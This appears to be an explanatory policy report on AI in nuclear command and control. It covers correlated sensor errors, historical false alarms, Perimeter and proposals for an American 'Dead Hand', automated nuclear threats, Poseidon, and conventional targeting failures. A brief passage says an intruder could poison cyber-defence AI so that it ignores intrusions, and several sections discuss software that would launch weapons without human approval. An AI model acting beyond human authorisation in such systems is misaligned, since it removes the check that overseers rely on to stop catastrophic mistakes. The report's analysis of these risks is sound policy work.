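A second sensor of the same quality greatly changes the result if it fails independently, meaning that a false alarm in one sensor does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Both sensors would then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But suppose one AI model interprets both sensors, and a tenth of the false alarms now come from the model and so appear in both. The table shows what to expect over 100 million days, which would include about 100 real attacks.

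| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors read by one model, which share a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| The same shared model, with a tenth as many false alarms from each sensor | 98 | about 100 | about 50% |

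Independence matters more than accuracy here. If engineers cut each sensor's false alarms to a tenth, an alarm from the shared system would still be no more likely to be real than false. To match the two independent sensors, they would have to cut false alarms to a thousandth of the original rate. Requiring agreement does mean missing slightly more attacks. In the table, the pair misses two in a hundred and a single sensor misses one.

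Using a single AI model to interpret data from every sensor could reduce the value of having several, because one error could affect the readings of more than one sensor. This could happen even if tests showed that the model interpreted each sensor's data better than the old software did. Sensors are never perfectly independent anyway, and nobody outside the programmes knows what share of errors the model would spread.

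The chance of an attack is also much harder to estimate than the performance of a sensor. If leaders in a crisis believed this chance had risen to one in a thousand per day, they should treat an alarm from the single sensor as about 91 per cent likely to be real. If they had overestimated the chance of attack, a false alarm they would dismiss in a quiet year could persuade them to launch.

### Why warning is hard to learn from data

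Machine learning depends on examples, but no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that established the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, made this his main objection in a January 2025 debate. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* quotes him: "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?"

The data shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. States test missiles, so there are recordings of launches. There is much less data on new hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight, or on the ways a warning system can fail. The most important judgement is whether an attack is coming, and Horowitz and colleagues find no data on what would reliably indicate a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A country preparing to strike first might also look much like one preparing to retaliate because it expects to be struck. A model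 might therefore learn to recognise a missile launch but not to tell whether an attack is coming.

Engineers can fill gaps in the training data with simulated data. Hruby and Miller describe using physical models of rocket combustion to supplement the records of missiles that have flown only a few times. This is reasonable for heat and motion because they follow physical laws. But a simulated attack plan reflects what its designers believe an enemy would do. A model trained on such plans may miss an attack that departs from them, and may assign high confidence to a false alarm that fits them.

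The lack of data also makes testing hard. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that its daily false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To confirm the 1-in-10,000 rate in the example, they would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could replay old recordings at high speed, but most of those come from peacetime. In a crisis, armies disperse missiles, fly more aircraft, jam signals and perhaps fire conventional missiles, all of which changes what the sensors pick up. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), a Chatham House article, describes this difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions.

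Scharre fears that years of good performance in peacetime would lead people to rely on the system, which would then fail when a crisis brought something new. He claimed that AI systems were "terrible at adapting to novelty" and that people adapt flexibly. General-purpose models have improved considerably since then, so the contrast is now overstated. His worry is still sound, because nobody can test how a model will handle a real nuclear attack before one happens.

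An enemy may also try to deceive the system, either to hide a real attack or to create a false one. A state has little reason to fake its own attack on a nuclear power, since that would invite retaliation. It has more reason to hide a real attack, though a third party might want to fake one to provoke a war between two other states. Hruby and Miller warn that the opacity of machine learning makes such tampering harder to detect and repair.

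Scharre compared warning systems with self-driving cars. Developers have huge amounts of real driving data, and the cars do well in many settings, yet some have driven without warning into concrete barriers, parked fire engines and pedestrians. He said that society may tolerate that error rate on the roads, and armed forces may even do so in conventional air strikes, but nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures".

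The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive about data but less so about tolerance for failure. A self-driving car acts on its own mistake within seconds, whereas several people would have to believe a mistaken missile warning before it led to a launch. The existing warning system has also failed in the past.

### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles. The report put NORAD on its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had actually detected the moon rising over Norway. Officers had good reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations session.

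The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. NORAD's computers displayed what looked like a large Soviet attack because simulated data had entered the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after a four-month investigation that testers could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

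Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and launch crews for Minuteman missiles received preliminary warnings. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack, and officials decided after about six minutes that there was no danger. Some officers had been sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

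A faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the device that prepared the messages, and it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, falsely showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Its screen cleared and then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false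 alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs this sequence from declassified documents, which differ on some details.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had noticed three things:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

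They could make the comparison with the sensors because the satellites and some of the radars sent data directly to every command post, bypassing the faulty device.

A phone call reporting a Soviet attack once woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. He was about to telephone the president when he learned that the report was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, but Podvig connects it with the alarm of 3 June 1980, whose timing fits a call in the middle of the night.

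In the best-known case, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system misread sunlight and clouds as the launch of five intercontinental missiles from the United States. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The system gave its confidence as "highest", but the officer on duty, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, put the chance of a real attack at 50/50. He knew the system was new, and he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with just five missiles. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Petrov would have felt less pressure to believe the warning if the screen had shown what the satellite actually measured, a "flash".

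On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose portable nuclear command terminal was activated. Tracking then showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how seriously Yeltsin and his advisers took the threat.

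### People caught the errors and caused some of them

These cases do not prove that a nuclear warning system is safe as long as people stay in charge of it, though Hart and Goldwater came close to that view. They wrote that the machines had produced false information in June 1980 but that "the human part correctly evaluated it", and they denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. The record supports them on the second point. By October 1980 the military had never called a missile attack conference, the last of its three levels of consultation and the one that brings in the president.

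People and their procedures also caused or prolonged several of the false alarms. In November 1979, test data reached a live warning system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, had warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's new computers, but the Air Force accepted them two months before the alarm. GAO (1985) later blamed lax test procedures as well as the faulty chip for the false warnings. In 1995, Norwegian officials properly notified Russia of a rocket launch, but a failure to pass the message on within Russia nearly made the notice useless.

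The response in 1980 is more troubling because the officers knew the data were false. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer still raised the consultation to its second level, a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater were told that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone understood there was no threat. The move automatically triggered further precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific after NORAD had judged the information to be false. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for holding the conference. He thinks the officers were following checklists that did not cover what to do when they distrusted the machine.

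Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted to Carter in a memo, *False Missile Alert* (1980), that a program installed after the first alarm to catch the error had failed to recognise it immediately. The bomber crews remained on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Starting the engines was reversible, and Hart and Goldwater defended it as a sensible way to protect the bombers, but a Soviet observer could not have known that a faulty chip had caused it.

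Five successes are also weak evidence that people will always catch an error. If they caught only 55 per cent of such errors, they would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching five in a row. Staff handled 147 possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980 without disaster, which is more reassuring, but very few looked like a massive attack.

AI could remove the clues that helped people recognize false alarms in the past. The numbers in June 1980 looked random and varied from one command post to another. A mistaken model might give every command post the same plausible account of an attack. If the model had also interpreted the sensor data, officers would have nothing separate to check that account against. Podvig argues that if the misleading screen had shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because the staff there might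 not have known how the algorithm produced it. Petrov, by contrast, could question his system's warning because it gave a simple number, five missiles.

But Podvig doubts that AI would make a fundamental difference. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the age of its technology. If planners assume that an attack could come at any minute, their checklists will make officers more likely to treat an alarm as real. He is right that AI did not create this problem, but it could worsen it by making a false alarm look like the result of careful analysis.

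### Could AI prevent false alarms?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could filter out some false alarms and leave people more time to consider the rest. Messmer argues that a model can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more fully than a person, which might give leaders time to de-escalate. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre in 2025, pointed out that the longer staff spend working out what is happening, the less time remains to decide what to do.

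Agahi describes three ways AI could help. It could rule out objects that do not move like missiles, compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. But she distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack.

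The five historical cases give this argument mixed support. Better classification could have helped in 1960 and 1983, when the equipment misread the moon and the sun. In 1995 the object was a rocket, so an accurate classifier would have confirmed the launch. The radar crew needed the message from Norway. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly and the errors arose later, so a better reading of the heat signatures would have made no difference. A program that compared the command posts' screens with the sensors might have found the fault sooner, but it could also have missed it, given that Brown's software fix failed.

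AI can shorten only part of the warning process. Ground-based radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes after a satellite first detects it, and faster software cannot reduce that delay. On 3 June 1980, ending a false alert took 33 minutes even though the sensors had shown no missiles from the start. Most of that time was spent on conferences and procedures rather than computation.

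A quicker way to gain time is to send the warning before a second sensor has confirmed it. Hruby and Miller consider this for cases in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts have already seen preparations. Leaders could start deliberating early and adjust their options if the radar later found nothing. Until then, however, they would be relying on a much less trustworthy warning. Hypersonic missiles make it more tempting not to wait for confirmation, because ground radar detects them later in their flight. Warning of them might depend entirely on satellites, in which case planners would need different kinds of satellite sensor to preserve an independent check.

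Software that filters out false alarms will sometimes filter out a real attack, and how much this matters depends on the country. A state that is confident of its second-strike capability can risk doubting a warning. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, because they fear that a surprise strike could destroy their nuclear forces. They would have reason to make a warning system more sensitive, which would produce more false alarms. Americans have also worried about missed attacks. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning.

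AI is most likely to reduce the risk if it adds a check without replacing existing ones. Each type of sensor would keep its own software, developed separately and trained on different data, and officers would still see the original readings beside the model's assessment. The model would output the sensor measurements before an interpretation, and could classify an event as unrecognised. Engineers could run it alongside the present system for years without letting it raise an alarm, and test it on past false alarms excluded from its training data. Hruby and Miller call for transparent systems that operators can understand and engineers test continuously. In 2021 they found that neither such systems nor the methods for testing them existed.

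The time that AI saves would reduce the risk of a mistake only if leaders used it for checking and discussion, and commanders might instead fill it with extra preparations for launch. A state that now expects to absorb an attack before responding could also switch to launch on warning if its warning systems improved. China has been developing an early-warning system with Russian help since at least 2019, according to Hruby and Miller. If China also prepared to launch on a warning from that system, a false alarm would be much more likely to lead to a Chinese launch than it is while China waits for proof of an attack.

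## Which other nuclear uses of AI add risk, and which reduce it?

Outside missile warning, the danger of AI in nuclear forces depends mostly on how directly the software affects a launch and how long people have to catch its mistakes. Software that predicts equipment faults or looks for intruders in a network would probably make nuclear forces safer. Experts disagree about software that advises leaders. Very few defend software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, but some leaders may want it because an opponent might find an automatic threat easier to believe.

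### How experts rank the uses

In 2021 Hruby and Miller compared the uses of AI they expected nuclear forces to consider within about ten years. They rated each use by its benefits, its risks and its effect on strategic stability, which is strongest when no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first. Like Hays's ratings, theirs are judgements, and they predate the wide use of language models.

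More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss the risks of nuclear uses of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the eight categories they used: the five official functions of nuclear command, plus research and development, communications, and diagnostics and maintenance. The participants agreed that risk varied greatly between categories, but they rated only two. They considered research and development less risky and the risk from decision support possibly extreme. Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked the categories more fully in a background paper for the meeting, but the other participants did not necessarily endorse his ranking.

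| Use of AI | 2021 assessment | 2026 roundtable participants | Long's background paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Not rated | Less risky | Benefits, but no risk ranking |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Not rated | Not ranked | Low risk |
| Force management | Not rated | Not ranked | Low risk |
| Communications | Lowest risk, stabilising | Not ranked | Lower risk |
| Planning | Manageable risk | Not ranked | Less risky |
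| Situation monitoring, including missile warning | Real benefits, needs care | Could add errors or improve analysis | Modest added risk |
| Decision-making (advice to leaders) | Real benefits, needs care | Possibly extreme risk | Risk rises as the software moves from reference to advice |
| Force direction (including automated launch) | Automated launch has the highest risk | Some rejected any weakening of fail-safes | Extreme risk if AI decides alone |
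| Autonomous delivery vehicles | High risk, destabilising | Not among the eight | Not covered |

Hruby and Miller agree with Long that communications are among the safer uses of AI and automated launch is among the most dangerous. The sharpest disagreement is about advice to leaders. The summary of the 2021 paper described decision-support tools as relatively low risk and probably stabilising. Some of the difference may be due to changes in the tools, since decision support suggested maps and simulations in 2021 but could mean a language model generating arguments for a course of action by 2026. The roundtable participants also seem to have been considering more than advice, because they feared that such software could automate the start of a catastrophe.

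### Maintenance, communications and cyber defence

Maintenance software uses patterns in repair records and sensor readings to predict which part will fail. If it misses a worn part, a missile or radio may be out of service until the next inspection, and if it flags a good one, technicians waste some time. Ordinary inspections would reveal both mistakes, provided they aren't cut to save money. Long thinks AI could also help prevent errors like those of 2007, when an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country.

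His suggestion that AI agents could help keep cryptographic keys up to date deserves more caution than he gives it. An agent that distributed the wrong keys could leave many crews unable to authenticate a genuine order, and the crews might not find out until such an order arrived.

In communications, AI could monitor the whole network, choose the best route for each message and find new routes after an attack. Hruby and Miller point out that American and Russian doctrine both allow a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. If a damaged network recovered within minutes, leaders would be under less pressure to use nuclear weapons in response. Staff could catch most routing failures by sending test messages and asking for receipts. They would find it harder to notice that one adviser had dropped out of an emergency conference, and Hays rated message routing as a medium risk because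 of failures like this.

Cyber defence may be the most useful of these applications, because a successful intrusion could be so dangerous. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

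AI can recognise unusual traffic on a network and help identify an attacker from past behaviour. But an intruder who tampered with the software or its data could train it to ignore the intrusion, and the operators would then see no sign of an attack and have no reason to investigate. Hruby and Miller recommend trying such tools on less sensitive military networks first, to find out what new weaknesses they bring. They also reported in 2021 that attackers were not yet successfully using AI to improve their methods, but a finding that old offers little reassurance now.

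AI can also help outside the command system by monitoring the cameras around a weapons store, or by searching satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret nuclear programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Hruby and Miller's paper, worked with another research group to test this idea and found that AI could use public trade data to expose previously unknown companies that might be involved in nuclear smuggling. Mistakes here are comparatively easy to catch, because an analyst can spend weeks checking a lead before anyone acts on it.

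A safe tool can become dangerous if people start using it for something else. For example, staff might start using a maintenance program to estimate how many missiles are ready to fire, and a planner might then rely on those estimates in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends "firebreaks", which would require new tests and new authorisation before anyone used a support tool for a more sensitive task.

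### Planning and advice to leaders

AI already contributes indirectly to nuclear planning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to sort satellite images, and planners base much of their nuclear and conventional targeting on those images. Long writes that this has not produced risky results so far. He thinks it may prevent errors like the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

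The risk of using AI in nuclear planning depends more on the time available for review than on the planning task. Analysts can check a peacetime plan over months. In "adaptive planning", staff write new options during a crisis, so a wrong target or a poor estimate of casualties is more likely to go unnoticed. Long warns that a sudden supply of new options could also overwhelm the people choosing among them. He sees much more risk in software that redesigns an attack already under way, for instance by assigning another missile to a target after the first one fails. This might let a state keep fewer weapons, but nobody could properly review the new plan before the missiles flew.

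The Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book", is a binder of reference material for American presidents to use in urgent decisions. Long imagines replacing it in small steps. The same pages might first appear on a tablet, then as three-dimensional displays with links to other databases. Later the software might infer what the president wanted to know, and finally recommend a course of action. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but each probably adds risk. The most important change seems to be from finding information to selecting it, because a president cannot easily notice what the software has left out.

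Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Soviet officials used a much simpler program, a computer model called VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. The officials gave it mostly information that fitted their existing fears, so it could have misled them even if it followed its rules perfectly. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

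Better information could also calm a crisis. Hruby and Miller suggest that if panic spread on social media, software might show that no massive attack was under way. They want any advisory system to always include non-nuclear options. One roundtable participant was more worried about speed, and argued that slow human channels such as diplomacy give both sides a chance to step back.

Bad advice is the hardest of these failures to catch because nobody can look up the correct response to a nuclear crisis, whereas a bad routing decision leaves a message undelivered. A later section covers some evidence from tests of language models in simulated crises. Errors may also enter nuclear systems from conventional ones. In 2020 Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 and the Pentagon's new conventional command network would have to inform each other. In 2014 Russia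 opened a command centre in Moscow that handles both nuclear and non-nuclear threats and offers senior officers possible responses. Russia has since announced that an upgrade will add AI to the centre.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

The Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation even after the death of its leaders. Hruby and Miller and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe roughly the same sequence:

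1. Someone in authority turned the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that would follow a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, and nobody deactivated it within a set period, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker.
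5. The officers could then launch special rockets that would transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

Leaders or commanders therefore still had to activate Perimeter, and the officers in the bunker had to act before anything was fired. Between these two steps, the system automated the transfer of authority. Long calls this "an algorithmic form of pre-delegation" and attributes it to Soviet politics. A state can prepare for its leader's death by naming successors or giving commanders launch authority in advance, and the United States has done both. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its civilian leaders did not trust the military enough to delegate.

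One important safety feature of Perimeter was that it waited for explosions, so a false missile warning like the one Petrov received could not have met its conditions. The system may even have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

The system could still have failed in other ways. Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggested that it could mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack, or that a terrorist attack on communication lines could lead to a launch. The officers in the bunker would have been the last check. They would have been in an especially weak position to question the machine, because they would have been cut off from their superiors and had little to go on besides its warning that their country was under nuclear attack.

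Perimeter is reportedly still a backup to Russia's main nuclear command system. Some media outlets have claimed that it now uses AI, but nobody has confirmed this.

### The proposal for an American "Dead Hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They said that Russian and Chinese modernisation, particularly hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, was shortening the time a president had to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" within that shorter time.

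This would be riskier than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter was designed to respond only after nuclear explosions, but a system meant to respond before an attack lands would presumably have to act on warning data, so a false alarm could trigger it.

The proposal drew immediate criticism. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as giving AI "control over the launch button". O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Hruby and Miller saw little reason to fight a nuclear war at machine speed, since nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter one. They also reported critics' worries about automation bias and about training such a system on simulated data. Cox and Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, insisted that accountable people must make the moral decision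 to use the weapons.

Lowther and McGiffin were right that new weapons can reduce warning time, but a president needs to decide within minutes only under a policy of launch on warning. American submarines could retaliate much later, and a successor could give the order. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, proposed using that extra time in a plan he called "decide under attack". During a suspected attack, the president would state what should happen if he or she died. Forces would carry out the order only after several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. The plan addresses the same fear as an automated system, and a false alarm would not trigger retaliation because no explosions would follow.

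Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated their call, but the US government has not adopted it. The idea may appeal more to a ruler who trusts neither his generals nor any successor. Long speculates that such a leader might want an AI imitation of himself to make the decision after his death, though it is unclear whether anyone could build a faithful one.

### An experiment with automated threats

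Perimeter was a defensive system, but a state could also automate its launch decisions to get its way in a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction. Theorists compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because a computer will carry out a suicidal instruction unless it has been programmed not to.

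Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces in this way, and said whether Britain should join the attack.

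The researchers surveyed two samples of the public and then 117 members of parliament (MPs). The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat Putin controlled. The figures for the MPs come from the researchers' 2025 preprint.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
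|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher: support for crossing the line about 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

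The MPs' answers are puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and preferred not to take the risk. They may also have thought that such an unusual threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters.

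Automating the threat also had less effect on the MPs than making it explicit. They first read a version in which Putin gave only a vague warning. Their opposition to crossing the line, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.39 when he made an explicit nuclear threat and by a further 0.18 when he automated it.

The results are good evidence that automation can affect opinion, but weaker evidence of what a government would do. The MPs were a small group asked about one imaginary crisis, without advisers or intelligence reports of their own. The survey also told everyone that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In a real crisis, governments would have to work out whether he was bluffing. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says the study found that automation made the threats more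 credible. That is true of the public samples but not of the MPs, whose views matter more for policy. The preprint more cautiously calls the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

### Why a stronger threat can be a more dangerous one

An automated threat would be believable because nobody could easily stop the launch after NATO had crossed the line. The same feature would make it dangerous, because the launch would also be hard to stop if the sensors wrongly indicated that NATO had crossed it.

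The previous section's hypothetical sensor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day. If a state connected it directly to a nuclear weapon for a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 0.3 per cent. If an officer had to approve the launch and rejected 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance would be 100 times lower, at about 0.003 per cent. The real risk for a threat like Putin's could be far higher, because the system would have to distinguish an attack from ordinary military flights around Estonia.

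An override would reduce this danger, but an opponent who knew about it would have less reason to believe the threat. When the researchers in the second public survey removed the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with the theory, but one change of wording can't prove it.

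Fear of an accident could help the state making the threat, since the other side might retreat to avoid one. It could also deter a leader from building the system, because he would be exposed to the same accident. Most rulers guard their control over nuclear weapons closely, and even the Soviet Union left the final step of Perimeter to officers. The experiment shows that some leaders might be tempted to build such a system. The human-control pledges do little to address that temptation in Russia, which has not made one.

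### Poseidon

Automation can also begin after a person has ordered a launch, as it could with Russia's underwater drone Poseidon. Putin announced the drone, which is nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed, in March 2018. Its likely targets include coastal cities, infrastructure and aircraft carrier groups. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

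Russia has not disclosed how autonomous its Poseidon drone is. It might follow a preprogrammed route, or use AI to detect and avoid obstacles. Hruby and Miller reasoned in 2021 that such a large warhead did not need precise aim, so the operators would probably choose the detonation site before launch. They judged the drone to be semi-autonomous. If they were right, Poseidon would not decide whether to start a nuclear war or whom to attack.

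The drone's navigation could still go wrong through a software fault, a cyberattack or false signals to its sensors. Operators might not find out, because radio waves travel poorly through seawater. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it reaches its target in about half an hour. A drone could take days to cross an ocean, and in that time the two sides might agree a ceasefire or discover that the launch was a mistake. The danger would be greater if Russia sent armed drones to wait near their targets before a war.

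Poseidon could also make Russia more confident of its second-strike capability, since American missile defences can't stop a weapon that travels underwater. Hruby and Miller think the unpredictability of autonomous nuclear weapons tends to cancel out this advantage, because an opponent who can't tell where one is going may assume the worst. They recommend a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Cox and Williams suggested banning or limiting only those that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Either measure would be as hard to verify as the human-control pledges.

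The United States has said it will not make its nuclear delivery systems autonomous. It may eventually fly its new B-21 bomber without a crew on some conventional missions, but it plans to keep every nuclear mission under human control.

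## What goes wrong when conventional forces use AI, and how bad can it get?

Armed forces have used automated weapons and targeting software long enough to have a record of fatal mistakes. The deadliest single incidents killed 290 people on an Iranian airliner in 1988 and more than 150 at an Iranian school in 2026, though software was at most part of the cause of either. Long bombing campaigns may have killed far more people through many smaller errors, but outsiders can't count those deaths. No conventional error has killed nearly as many people as a nuclear war would. A state might deliberately kill on that scale with huge numbers of autonomous weapons, but it would have great trouble getting them to their victims.

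### How the errors arise

A targeting program, like a person, can misidentify something because a harmless lorry and one carrying rockets may look alike from above. Machine-learning programs can also give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from those in their training data. In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When engineers gave it images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about a quarter of the time but still reported about 90 per cent confidence.

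Bad weather can also make targeting software less accurate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer software may do better, but an army at war keeps encountering new camouflage, damaged vehicles and bad weather.

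Other errors come from the data. If a record still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, the missile will hit the wrong building even if the software processes the record perfectly. A person reviewing the target might catch the mistake, but only with enough time and a source other than the faulty record.

Software can also repeat one mistake across many strikes. A careless analyst affects only the targets on that analyst's desk, whereas a fault in a shared program or database can affect every headquarters that uses it. The number of wrongful strikes before anyone corrects such a fault is

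strikes per day × share affected by the fault × days until someone fixes it

Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of targets and takes three days to find and fix. A force that hits 100 targets a day will make three wrongful strikes in that time, and one that hits 1,000 a day will make 30. To do no worse than the slower force, the faster one must either find and fix the fault in about seven hours or cut the share of affected targets to 0.1 per cent.

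### From the Vincennes to Ukraine

The best-known cases involve very different software, and the evidence that it contributed to the deaths also varies a great deal.

| Case | Software | Deaths | Evidence that automation contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Rule-based combat system | 290 | Good evidence of a poor display, none of a sensor fault |
| Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003 | Rule-based air defence | 3 | Strong, from official inquiries |
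| Israeli targeting in Gaza, from 2023 | Machine learning | Unknown | Detailed but anonymous testimony, which the army disputes |
| Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine | Image recognition | Unknown | Very little on errors |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Data fusion with AI | More than 150 | Officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry |

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

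Navy investigators recovered the ship's data tapes, so it is fairly certain what Aegis recorded. They concluded that the system had worked as designed, and blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. But the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. His crew had to read it from smaller displays and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The ship had the correct data, but the design of the displays made them easy to misread in a hurry.

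The Patriot shootings are clearer failures of automation. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The device that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working, and the battery fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

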